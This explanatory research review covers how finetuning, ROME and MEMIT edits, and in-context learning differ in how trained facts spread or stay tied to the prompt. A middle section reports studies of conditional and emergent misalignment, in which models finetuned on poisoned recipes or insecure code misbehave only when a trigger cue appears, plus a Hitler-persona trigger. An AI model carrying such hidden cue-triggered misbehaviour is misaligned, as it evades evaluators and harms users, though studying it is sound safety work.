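- **Same relation:** "Who is the founder of Amazon?"

The table shows the average probability of the edit target in GPT-J, an open model from 2021. Plain finetuning trains the model on a statement of the new fact. ROME and MEMIT are editing methods that calculate a change to selected weights.

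| Test | Before editing | Plain finetuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distracting prefix | 4.60% | 77.43% | 26.13% | 18.30% |
| Multi-hop question | 0.27% | 42.51% | 41.03% | 25.80% |
| Same subject | 0.63% | 37.5% | 54.15% | 33.45% |
| Same relation | 0.31% | 56.46% | 2.51% | 0.95% |

The last row is the closest to the celebrity test, because its questions have a familiar form and call for the same kind of answer but are about somebody or something else. After plain finetuning, GPT-J gave the edit target an average probability of 56% on these questions. The target's probability after the edited question itself can be at most 100%, which is less than twice as high. Finetuning therefore mostly raised the target's baseline across questions of this form, by about 5.2 nats, while the target's association with the right question can be at most 0.6 nats.

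This is an extreme case because each edit has only one target. The celebrity data has dozens of target names, so no single name could become this likely after every description.

Zhang and colleagues also report an Editing Overfit Score, which is easy to misread. In words, they define it as the proportion of cases where the model favours the edit target over the correct answer. Their formula counts the opposite:

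Editing Overfit Score = share of questions where P(right answer) > P(edit target)

The results tables follow the formula, so a higher score is better.

This score amounts to a two-option multiple-choice test scored by likelihood. A model with no relevant knowledge and no preference between the options would get about 50%. On same-relation questions, plain finetuning lowered the scores of all three models to below chance, from 84.28% to 9.74% in GPT-J, from 82.92% to 18.83% in Llama-2-7B and from 79.61% to 40.81% in GPT-2 XL.

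Among the celebrity experiments, these results come closest to replicating Gemini's bias toward trained names, because they compare the right answer directly with a trained one. They also show that a trained completion can displace an answer the model had already learned.

On same-subject questions, the trained completion seems to have spread either almost completely or hardly at all. After plain finetuning, GPT-J gave the edit target an average probability of 37.5% and the right answer only 0.38%, yet the right answer was more probable than the target on 61.5% of the questions. These figures are compatible only if the target had an average probability of at least 96% on the remaining questions and almost none elsewhere. The type of answer might explain the split. A model taught that the musician Spike Hughes comes from Philadelphia could easily answer "Philadelphia" to another question about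 a place, but not when asked for his profession. The paper doesn't say which questions were affected, though, and it gives two of these three figures to fewer decimal places than the rest of the table, so they may be less reliable.

### Following the subject or the relation

ROME's low figure for same-relation questions follows from how it works. It treats one layer of the network as a memory in which a key retrieves a value. The key, k\*, is the layer's state at the last token of the subject, here "Microsoft". ROME finds a value, v\*, that makes the model produce the edit target, then changes the layer's weight matrix W so that k\* retrieves v\*.

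From the update formula in Zhang and colleagues, one can work out what happens to any other key, k. The value it retrieves changes by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

C is a matrix calculated from Wikipedia text that describes how keys usually vary. The fraction is 1 for Microsoft's key and close to 0 for a key that has little in common with Microsoft's after adjusting for this usual variation. The edit therefore has little effect at the word "Amazon".

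When a prompt begins with "Microsoft", however, the edit pushes the model towards Steve Jobs by the same amount at that word, whatever the rest of the prompt asks. This is because a left-to-right model can't use later words when it computes its internal state at "Microsoft". Only later processing can take the rest of the question into account.

Plain finetuning links the target to the prompt as a whole. The difference shows up in all three models, as the average probabilities of the edit target show:

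| Model | Shared with the edit | Before editing | Plain finetuning | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Subject | 0.50% | 2.80% | 35.39% |
| GPT-2 XL | Relation | 0.33% | 11.99% | 1.01% |
| GPT-J | Subject | 0.63% | 37.5% | 54.15% |
| GPT-J | Relation | 0.31% | 56.46% | 2.51% |
| Llama-2-7B | Subject | 0.74% | 9.74% | 21.82% |
| Llama-2-7B | Relation | 1.18% | 23.12% | 2.09% |

Finetuning always spread further to questions with the same relation, and ROME to questions with the same subject. The size of the effect varied widely between models, so GPT-J's 56% isn't typical even of this small group.

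Putting the edited statement before a question about the same relation brings the statement's subject back into the prompt. In GPT-J edited with ROME, this raised the target's probability from 2.51% to 26.13%. Some of the increase is unrelated to the edit, because the prefix contains the target's name. The prefix also raised the target's probability in the unedited model, from 0.31% to 4.60%.

A model can make some use of a new fact and still overuse the target. On multi-hop questions, ROME raised GPT-J's average probability for the right answer from 5.20% to 17.96%, but it raised the target's probability much more, to 41.03%.

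### Negated sentences and true-or-false questions

If the subject alone is enough to trigger the target, words that reverse a sentence's meaning may have little effect. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this with nine editing methods on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In one example, they changed the answer to "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" from French to English, then added "not" to the end of the prompt. The edited models still tended to answer "English".

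The table gives the share of prompts to which Llama-3-8B, edited with MEMIT, responded with exactly the edit target.

| Dataset | Plain prompt | Negated prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Counterfact | 98.2% | 69.4% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% |

Negating the sentences used for the edit also made little difference. After being edited on Multi-Counterfact with sentences such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English", the model still answered the plain prompt with the edit target 81.5% of the time.

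These results may partly reflect how the models handle negation in general. The paper doesn't report how the unedited models completed the negated prompts, and they might have been just as likely to answer "French". The Wiki-Counterfact result also shows that "not" can sometimes make a large difference.

The same paper also tests edited facts with true-or-false questions. After editing with MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B produced the target 93.4% of the time on the plain prompt from Multi-Counterfact, but it was right only 37.3% of the time when asked whether a statement such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" was true or false. The low score might reflect a general tendency to answer "false". Still, the edited model produced "English" far more reliably than it accepted the statement containing it.

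Edits to very different facts may work through much the same mechanism. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) attributes ROME and MEMIT edits to "overattention", excessive attention that earlier research had linked to changes in unrelated knowledge. A single sparse mask, which disables a small part of the network, reversed over 80% of the edits it was trained on and 70% of those it wasn't. The original facts were therefore still in the model, and the edits had only suppressed them.

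### Changes that a comparison with the target misses

Tests of editing usually take a question that the edit shouldn't affect and check only whether the original answer is still more likely than the edit target. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B at once. By the usual measure, the model's score on Multi-Counterfact fell only from 89.3% to 87.7%. But its most likely next token stayed the same on only 76.8% of these questions, and on about 46% of those in ZsRE.

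With 2,000 targets, an edited model could answer a question with the target of a different edit, and the usual comparison wouldn't detect it. The Gemini experiment could detect more of these errors because its wrong options could include any of the trained names.

However, a change in the next token isn't evidence that a trained completion has taken over. The model may have switched to another correct answer or a different way of starting the same one. On ZsRE, the share of unrelated questions for which its answer exactly matched the dataset's rose from 0.2% to about 5%, so some changes were improvements by that measure. Perhaps the edits taught it to give short, direct answers.

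Liu and colleagues also found that a common scoring method gives models credit for answers they can't produce on their own. The method uses teacher forcing, as in training, so the model predicts each token of the answer after being given the correct tokens before it. On ZsRE questions that the unedited Llama-3-8B had got wrong, the model predicted 37.6% of the answer tokens correctly under this method, because later tokens are often easy to guess from the first, like "Hawthorne" after "Uriah". This is another reason to prefer tests that compare the first tokens of an answer before and after training.

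### Whole documents about one claim

Most of these models are small or several years old. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) finetuned a larger and newer one, Llama 3.3 70B, on tens of thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and academic papers, that all supported a single false claim. In one case, the claim was that the ALS drug Relyvrio had strong trial results and won unanimous approval from the US Food and Drug Administration.

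They then asked three kinds of question that didn't call for the claim:

| Relation to the claim | Question | How Relyvrio came up in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Close | How the FDA evaluates drugs for rare neurological diseases | As a recent example of the process |
| Distant | What to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy | As an example of a complex treatment |
| Unrelated, but with trigger words | How to make committee votes moving in a novel about a drug salesperson | As part of a character's story |

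Models trained on the documents alone mentioned the subject of the false claim much more often than the original model did. Mixing in ordinary web text and masking a special prefix reduced this, especially on the more distant questions, but didn't eliminate it.

This is a looser kind of spread than Gemini's preference for trained names. Any mention of the drug or the committee's vote counted, even an accurate one. The answers also addressed the questions. When asked for help with a novel, the model wrote a scene that included Relyvrio.

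In the same study, Slocum and colleagues asked models what they had recently been finetuned on. The models named the implanted subject about equally often whether the information was described in the question as true or false. The researchers infer that the subject had become more prominent in the models' processing, whether or not the models treated the claim as true.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found a constant shift in hidden states, which may reflect the same prominence. The shift was generally harder to read at later tokens, possibly because the model has more context by then, although the paper doesn't test that explanation.

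### What the affected prompts have in common

Trained completions spread most easily to prompts that share something with the training example. In the vermilion experiment, the shared feature was the type of answer, since sand and joy have little else in common. With ROME, it was mainly the subject, and in the distracting-prefix test, it was the wording of the whole edited statement.

None of these features seems necessary. The founder's name became a likely answer both to a question about who founded a company and to one about which university somebody attended, though the two call for different types of answer. "Vermilion" spread to prompts with a different subject.

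The experiments don't show how much each feature contributes, because the features overlap. "Who is the founder of Amazon?" shares both its wording and its type of answer with the question about Microsoft. The prompts about sand and water use the word "color", as the training text does. A better test would vary one feature at a time. After teaching a model that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft, one could ask it who painted the Mona Lisa, which also calls for a person's name but has a different subject and relation. One could also ask when the founder of Amazon was born, which keeps some of the wording but calls for a date.

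It is therefore too strong to say that finetuned models always produce trained completions regardless of context. Barrington's description is especially likely to elicit one, because it has the same form and type of answer as the training prompts, and the model has no well-practised answer to give instead. The same model might show no preference for Hawthorne's name if asked about the colour of sand.

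## When does finetuned behaviour follow the prompt, and when does it ignore it?

In the distracting-prefix test, a sentence in the prompt made an edited model more likely to give its trained answer. Finetuned models can also ignore a sentence that states the answer, or behave quite differently because of a cue that shouldn't matter. All these cases might occur because a model learns to depend on a feature of the prompt when that feature helps it predict the training targets.

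The entropies from the toy village can express this. If F is the feature, R is the rest of the prompt and Y is the target, the feature is worth

I(Y;F|R) = H(Y|R) − H(Y|R,F)

bits to an ideal predictor. It is worth nothing if the rest of the prompt already settles the answer, or if the feature is the same in every training example.

### When the prompt states the answer

*Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) tracks how much models rely on the prompt as instruction finetuning proceeds. It uses questions like the following. A prompt contains a passage in which an earthquake destroys Kabul and Afghanistan moves its capital to Herat, and then asks for the capital. An answer that contains "Herat" counts towards counterfactual accuracy, which measures reliance on the prompt, while one that contains "Kabul" counts towards parametric accuracy, which measures reliance on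 memory.

Researchers wrote 400 questions about invented world events and altered the biographies of 500 real people. They also asked models to give famous sayings a new ending, such as "heavy" instead of "fonder" after "Absence makes the heart grow". They finetuned Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B on three general instruction datasets (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca) for up to two passes over the data, and repeated the tests every 50 training steps.

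As Llama 2 was finetuned on TULU, its reliance on the prompt first rose and then fell. Its counterfactual accuracy went from 40% to almost 90% on world events, and from 40% to 70% on sayings, before declining on both. Scores on standard benchmarks, including one for reading comprehension, kept improving, so a developer who watched only those would have missed the decline. Adding an instruction to answer only from the context didn't prevent the decline.

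When the model ignores the prompt here, its answer usually comes from its original training rather than from finetuning, so this doesn't replicate Gemini's preference for trained names. Finetuning made the model rely less on the prompt relative to its memory, even for facts that it hadn't been finetuned on. About 5% of Alpaca's examples mention countries or their capitals, and when Goyal and colleagues removed them, reliance on the prompt still fell in a test about capitals.

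### Examples that don't need the context

Goyal and colleagues trace the fall to training examples that a model can answer without the context. For example, two training examples might each say that somebody loved playing the violin and then ask which instrument that person played. The model may be able to answer without that sentence if the person is Albert Einstein, but it needs the sentence if the person is an unknown woman called Emmy. Suppose, with made-up figures, that without the sentence the model gives "violin" a probability of 80% for Einstein and 5% for Emmy. Using the sentence can then reduce its loss by at most 0.3 bits for Einstein and 4.3 bits for Emmy.

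Examples like Emmy's have the highest loss at first, so they dominate the early updates and push the model to attend to the context. Once it does, more of the remaining loss comes from examples like Einstein's, which the model can reduce by relying on memory. Goyal and colleagues prove that this shift from context to memory occurs in a one-layer transformer, but only for the first two training steps and with a suitable learning rate. They also prove that a training step can link Emmy's own name to the violin, which makes the sentence less useful for training the model to use the context the next time it appears.

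Their filtering experiments support this account. Only about 30% of Alpaca's examples have a separate context, but training on those alone didn't prevent the fall. Removing the quarter of examples whose answers were easiest to predict without the context almost eliminated the fall. The same filter worked on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which the passage always contains the answer word for word. The removed examples may differ in other ways, such as answer length, but the experiments are still much better evidence than the two-step proof.

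Goyal and colleagues also tried adding examples whose context contradicts well-known facts. With one such example for every ten in Alpaca, the model relied more on altered biographies but was no more likely to give famous sayings the endings requested in the prompt. Its SQuAD accuracy fell from 76% to 62%. The model apparently learned to follow one kind of altered passage rather than prompts in general.

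### Base models and their instruct versions

Results from newer models suggest that the wording of the context matters a lot. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared three base models with the instruct versions that their developers released. They put a false fact in the prompt, either as a bare sentence ("Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball") or as a longer passage with supporting details. The table shows how often each model followed the false fact.

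| Model | Bare sentence, base | Bare sentence, instruct | Passage, base | Passage, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

The instruct models were much more likely to reject a bare falsehood, but they nearly always accepted the longer passage. The first result arguably isn't a failure, since most users would probably want a model to doubt an unsupported claim about Messi. The second seems to conflict with the decline that Goyal and colleagues found, because their invented world events also came in coherent passages. But the two studies use different models and training data, and comparing finished models can't show a rise and fall during training.

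*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) also found that base models were generally at least as likely as instruct models to agree with a prompt that contradicted what they had learned. One exception was Qwen3-8B, whose instruct version agreed with the prompt 18.1% more than its base version did.

The instruct models in Pandere and colleagues' study still had the mechanism for using the prompt. A transformer's attention is split among many parallel units called heads, and largely the same heads handled these conflicts before and after instruction tuning. Disabling the five heads most important for following the context cut the base models' reliance on it by 31 to 83 percentage points, while disabling random heads in the later layers had almost no effect. Instruction tuning seems to have adjusted the influence of these heads without replacing them.

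### Training with worked examples in the prompt

If usefulness determines what a model learns to rely on, developers should be able to control what it relies on by choosing what goes in their training prompts. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, tested this by finetuning four open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on prompts with up to five solved examples before the one to be solved. They worked mainly on translation from English into German, Hindi, Tamil and Lithuanian. The results depended on how they chose the examples.

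| Examples in the training prompts | Test prompt has a close match | Test prompt has no close match |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Little benefit from the match | Good |
| Most similar to the target | Good | Often weaker |
| Mixture of both, plus some paraphrases | Among the best | Competitive |

Randomly chosen example translations rarely help with the next sentence, so models finetuned with them in the prompt learned to translate from their weights and made little use of the examples. When the prompt included a closely matching example, these models did worse than models finetuned without examples. Models finetuned with similar examples relied on them too much, because the examples reduced the need to learn translation itself.

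The models sometimes copied from the prompt too. When asked to translate "The list below contains adverse reactions seen in clinical trials" into Lithuanian, a Qwen model copied the translation of a sentence about the lactose in a tablet. A Llama model, given a sentence about the Iraq Study Group, copied the Tamil translation of a sentence about a fire at Abu Ghraib prison. The two sentences shared only the word "Iraq". These completions are as unsuited to the question as Gemini's, which came from training.

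It's less clear how often blind copying happens. Malu and colleagues measured copying with what they describe as a stress test, in which they shuffled the translations so that none was next to its own source sentence. A model scores highly if its output resembles any translation in the prompt except the one now attached to a paraphrase of the test sentence. The correct translation is among those that count, so a model that ignored the examples and translated well would also score highly. The two printed cases are better evidence that blind copying occurs, but they don't show how often.

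In the mixture, half of the training prompts had random examples, a quarter had the examples most similar to the target sentence, and a quarter had one similar example among random ones. In about a tenth of the prompts of the first two kinds, a paraphrase of the target sentence with the correct translation replaced one example. The mixture is meant to make the model compare each example with the target to find out whether the example is useful.

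Malu and colleagues argue that contrast within a prompt is important for this, but their own tests don't establish it. When they removed the paraphrases, a plain mixture of random and similar prompts did just as well. A stronger result is that models trained with a paraphrase available for every sentence, and always given the most similar examples, did well when the test prompt had a close match and much worse when it didn't. During training, their prompts had almost always contained a nearly complete answer.

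In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) tested usefulness more directly. They finetuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Every training prompt contained eight documents, of which none, four or all eight came from the same field as the question. Models trained with more relevant documents did better when the test documents supported the right answer. They did worse without documents, and misleading documents led them to wrong answers more often. The number of documents in the training prompts never changed, so their relevance must have made the difference.

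### Behaviour that waits for a cue

Training data can also make an incidental cue useful. Researchers have found many examples while studying emergent misalignment, in which a model finetuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that common remedies can restrict the bad behaviour to prompts that resemble the training data without removing it.

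In one experiment, GPT-4o was finetuned on recipes. A fifth were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. Knowing whether a dish contains fish therefore removes all 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether its recipe is poisonous. The finetuned model gave no misaligned answers to standard test questions, such as how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about making a quick buck in the maritime industry. It also gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

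In a second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed ordinary helpful chat with coding examples in which the assistant writes insecure code without saying so. They then asked general questions, with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

| Model | Share of insecure code in training | Standard questions | With the Python format |
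|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

When all the training data are insecure code, a coding format doesn't distinguish bad answers from good ones, but it does once good chat answers are added. With even 10% chat in the training data, GPT-4o gave almost no bad answers to the standard questions.

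Finetuning on chat after the insecure code, instead of alongside it, left much less misalignment. After 10,000 chat examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time with the Python format, though this was about ten times its rate without the format.

A model can also miss a distinction that didn't help it predict its training data. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) finetuned four open models on 1,000 examples in which selection by sex is normal, such as animal breeding. On questions about gender equality among people, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. The training examples were unobjectionable, but none was about people, so distinguishing people from livestock didn't help the models predict the answers.

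In another version, the training examples were about handling research data, where openness is appropriate, and the test questions were about app users' private data. Adding 50 good answers about private data brought misalignment back to roughly its original level, while adding up to 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably reduce it. The rule predicts this because only the 50 examples make it useful to distinguish research data from private data. But the test covers only private data, so it can't show whether the models learned that distinction or became more cautious about all data.

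Bakman and colleagues also tested whether similar hidden states cause the spread, as the calculation of a single training step suggests. During finetuning, they subtracted the average hidden state of the test questions from the states of the training questions, which made the two less alike. Misaligned answers became much less common in most cases. The models also learned the training data less well, with a final loss of 1.32 instead of 0.94, which could account for some of the improvement.

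### Alice, Bob and a label

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a model that both follows a cue and ignores it. They put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each of 375 multiple-choice science questions and wrote responses from two characters, who both begin by giving their names. Alice answers correctly after label A and refuses after label B, while Bob does the reverse.

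The finetuning data had 1,500 examples, with two labels and two characters, Alice and Bob. After finetuning, Gemma 3 1B answered as each character about half the time, regardless of the label.

Barzdukas and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy after label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65. After label B it fell from 0.40 to 0, even though the questions were identical. Training on label B instead had the opposite effect.

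Their explanation is that training changed how often the model answered as each character, but not how the characters behaved. Suppose character i has weight wᵢ, which is its share of the answers, and earns an average reward rᵢ on the training questions. The weights come from adjustable scores ηᵢ, in the same way that a model's probabilities come from its logits. Gradient ascent on the overall average reward, R̄, then changes each score at the rate

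dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ (rᵢ − R̄)

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weight. If Alice gets 60% of the label-A questions right and Bob refuses them all, the average reward R̄ starts at 0.3. Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.15, and Bob's falls at the same rate. Alice eventually takes over. Her weight doesn't depend on the label, so she also takes over after label B, where she refuses to answer.

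On these assumptions, accuracy after label A should double from 0.30 to 0.60. The published figures start higher because the model always gave its most likely answer in those tests, which magnified small imbalances between Alice and Bob. When Barzdukas and colleagues instead sampled answers according to their probabilities, accuracy did rise from 0.30 to 0.60 in preliminary runs.

In the terms used for the celebrities, "I am Alice" gained a higher baseline probability. Because it succeeded after label A, the model usually opens with it after label B too, where it leads to a refusal. The refusal does depend on the label, but the model learned that dependence in the earlier finetuning, when the label helped to predict the answer. A drop from 0.40 to 0 can therefore happen when the model gives the same opening whatever the prompt says, then a refusal that depends on the prompt.

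The same thing happened in three other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and when two different sets of questions replaced the labels. But Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately put Alice and Bob into the model. They present the result as proof that such a failure is possible, not as evidence that ordinary finetuned models contain such characters.

### Where the rule fits poorly

A model doesn't always learn to depend on an informative feature. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained small models from scratch on four artificial tasks, with worked demonstrations in the prompt. For operations on bits and strings, the models relied on the demonstrations more as their number grew. For arithmetic modulo 10, reliance didn't change, and for a letter-substitution cipher it changed only with the longest prompts. Uzunoglu and colleagues propose that models come to rely on the context when doing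 so is simpler than learning the task. This rule is harder to test because it requires knowing which solution is simpler for a given model.

Models can also come to depend on a cue even if it never varies in training. Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, always with an instruction to answer trivia wrongly. Developers train under a fixed instruction like this to stop bad behaviour from spreading, and this training did prevent general misalignment when the instruction was absent. But when the instruction was present, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time, or 11.6% if it had written the training answers itself.

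The instruction was in every example, so by the formula it was worth zero bits. It still mattered, probably because GPT-4.1 could already follow it. The instruction made the wrong answers likely before finetuning, so finetuning had less to change in how the model behaves without it. Whether part of a prompt is useful therefore depends on the model's earlier training as well as on the new data.

Models also don't always respond to what a cue means. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer personal questions as Hitler when given the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Some of the models also called themselves Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters. The rates varied widely between training runs, so it would be hard to predict which wordings will set off the behaviour.

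Commercial models show similar quirks, but outsiders usually can't inspect their training data. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, report that when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. They suspect that something about the form of the question triggers a habit of contradicting the user, but they could only infer this from Claude's answers. They traced many such failures in Tülu 3, an open model, to patterns in its public training data.

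## Why do models do better when the facts are in the prompt?

With the whole training set in its prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash named nearly every celebrity correctly, while finetuning on the same sentences left its accuracy near zero. The correct names belonged to people whose sentences always put the name first, and the prompt had twice as many sentences about people described in both orders. A model that favoured common names would therefore have done badly, so Gemini must have used each description to find the matching name.

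### Looking something up in the prompt

At each token, an attention head forms a query, u, and compares it with a key, kᵢ, from every earlier token. Each earlier token also supplies a value, vᵢ, which is the information the head can pass on. Leaving out a scaling constant, the head's output is a weighted average of the values:

output = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(u · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(u · kⱼ)

Tokens whose keys match the query get most of the weight.

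*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a pair of attention heads that together continue a pattern from the prompt. Suppose the prompt contains "A B" and later "A" again. A head in an early layer has already copied information about the first A to the position of B. The induction head, in a later layer, uses that information to attend to B and makes B more likely to come next. This takes two layers because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, B and the second A have nothing in common at first.

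When a question repeats the description of Daphne Barrington, an induction head can't retrieve her name by itself, because it copies what came after the match and her name came before. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra et al., 2025) describes an anti-induction head, which finds an earlier copy of the current token and retrieves the token before that copy. This is possible because the earlier copy has already received information about its predecessor. In a sentence about Barrington, the words of the description can also receive information about her name, since they come after it. A head can then match the description in the question to those words and pass on the name.

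Models are less practised at retrieving what comes before a token than what comes after it. Veitsman and colleagues gave Llama and Qwen models strings of up to 50 letters and digits and asked for the token just before or just after a given one. Other things being equal, the token after was always easier to retrieve, which the researchers connect to stronger induction circuits. So models have a directional bias when they retrieve from the prompt too, but Gemini succeeded despite it.

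Only a few attention heads do most of the copying. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) found that about 3% to 6% of heads retrieve at least a tenth of the answer tokens from the prompt. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) notes that counting exact copies may miss heads that match by meaning, which matters if a question rewords the description. Nobody has published Gemini's attention patterns on the celebrity sentences, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that the mechanism is more complex in large models than in the small models where researchers have learned what heads do by disabling them. It is therefore a natural inference, but still an inference, that Gemini found Barrington this way.

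Long prompts make the search harder because a weak match can get little of the head's attention when there are many other tokens. As a made-up example, suppose a prompt has 3,600 sentences, each with one token that might match, and 30 of the sentences are about Barrington. If u · k is 3 higher for the tokens in those 30 sentences than for the rest, together they get only 14% of the head's attention. With a lead of 5 they get about 55%, and with a lead of 10 they get over 99%.

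### What finetuning stores instead

By the earlier calculation of a training step, finetuning on many examples changes a name's logit after a new prompt x′ by roughly

Σᵢ cᵢ h(xᵢ) · h(x′)

where xᵢ is the text before the name in example i, and cᵢ is larger the worse the model predicted it. This resembles attention, because past text counts for more if it matches the present text. But the sum includes only text that came before the name, such as "Ever heard of". In a prompt, the words after the name have keys too, so the description can lead back to it.

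Chlon and Huang (2026) prove in *When Thoughts Become Memory* that reading a context has the same effect on an attention head as changing its weights, except that the model recomputes the size of each contribution for every query. Finetuning makes one fixed change, which has to work for every later prompt.

A model can fail to retrieve a fact stored in its weights even when the question follows the same order as the training text. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained small models on invented countries and their capitals. One model was first trained on 1,000 facts written only as statements, and another on the same facts in five forms, including "Capital of A: B". Both were then trained identically on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements like "The capital of X is Y".

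Both models completed "The capital of X is" correctly more than 99% of the time. Given "- Capital of X:", a form that neither had seen, the first model scored 0.0% and the second 97.7%. The table shows how accuracy depended on what came before the new facts.

| Earlier training | "- Capital of X:" | "The capital of X:" |
|---|---|---|
| Other capitals, as statements only | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Other capitals, in five forms | 97.7% | 99.3% |
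| Other capitals, with wrong answers | 63.9% | 72.4% |
| Currencies | 90.0% | 98.7% |

Even wrong capitals helped a good deal, so the earlier training must have taught the model how to respond to a kind of request. The first model still scored 0.0% on the list form after four times as much training on the new statements. But its accuracy rose to 96.3% when Jang and colleagues replaced its hidden state just before the answer with the state that the trained wording produces. The facts were therefore in the weights, but the new wording didn't lead the model to retrieve them.

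The experiment shows how narrow a route can be. All these requests go from country to capital, so it doesn't show that a route from capital to country existed or that a similar replacement would open one. Putting the facts in the prompt has an advantage because the model can search the text itself when the question arrives.

### The same comparison with other facts

Lampinen and colleagues compared the two methods on several datasets besides the celebrity one. The simplest has 100 comparisons between made-up things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated in ten training examples with different opening words. The model then has to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". It again does better with the facts in the prompt than after finetuning, but the gap is smaller than with the celebrities. This may be partly because the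 wrong option contains no rival name for finetuning to favour.

Another dataset has 69 syllogisms, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The model scores six possible statements about troff and yomp, so guessing would be right about a sixth of the time. Finetuning did better than that. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that word associations are enough for some syllogisms. After "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z", a model may rate "All X include Z" as likely without using any logic. This shortcut fails for most forms of syllogism, and putting the facts in the prompt worked much better than finetuning.

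The largest dataset, which includes the gruds and telk, disguises 110 real categories of animals and objects with nonsense words. Each category has between one and six properties of its own and inherits others from its parent category. The training set is 2,200 short encyclopedia-style articles. The table shows how much having the articles in the prompt helped on each of the four kinds of test question.

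| Test | What the model must do | Advantage of the prompt over finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Recognise a trained fact in new words but the same order | Some |
| Reversal | Go from "gruds are a type of abmes" to "abmes include gruds" | Larger |
| Syllogism | Combine "gruds are abmes" and "abmes are rony" | Larger |
| Held-out category | Infer a category's properties when training gives only its parent | Minimal |

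The paper shows these scores as bars without printing the numbers, so it is clearer which method scored higher than by how much. The two methods were also imperfectly matched, because on the largest datasets the prompt held only a random eighth of the documents to avoid the interference that longer prompts caused. This probably lowered the prompt's scores, so its true advantage may be larger.

Held-out categories were hard for both methods. Even with the text in the prompt, the model evidently has trouble finding a category's parent, and then the parent's properties, among hundreds of articles full of unfamiliar words.

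Unfamiliar words seem to lower performance by themselves. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, Gemini scored considerably lower with the facts in the prompt. They suspect that a model uses a long prompt less well if it doesn't already know the words in it. This could correspond to weaker matches in the attention calculation.

Model size matters too. On some tests, including syllogisms, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse with the facts in its prompt than after finetuning. In preliminary experiments with an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, prompting worked better with few examples, but only finetuning improved steadily as examples were added.

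Finetuned models probably scored above chance on reversals in the 110-category data because other facts supported the right answers. Two later studies make this explanation more convincing. Chaudhry and colleagues separated reversals into those a model could work out from other trained facts and those it could not. Gemini 2.5 Flash, trained to reason before answering, did far better on the first kind, but on the second kind it remained well behind a model with the facts in its prompt. The other study directly weakened the associations that supported the right answers.

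### Bringing old text back into the prompt

That study is *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025). The title comes from experiments in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze, ignored the food and water there, and later went straight to them when hungry or thirsty. The researchers argue that language models rarely learn this way from training. What a model learns from a text depends on the task it was doing with that text.

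For example, a model trained on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" can say whom Plato taught, whether or not the sentence is in its prompt. It can also say who taught Aristotle if the sentence is in the prompt, but it is expected to fail if the sentence isn't there.

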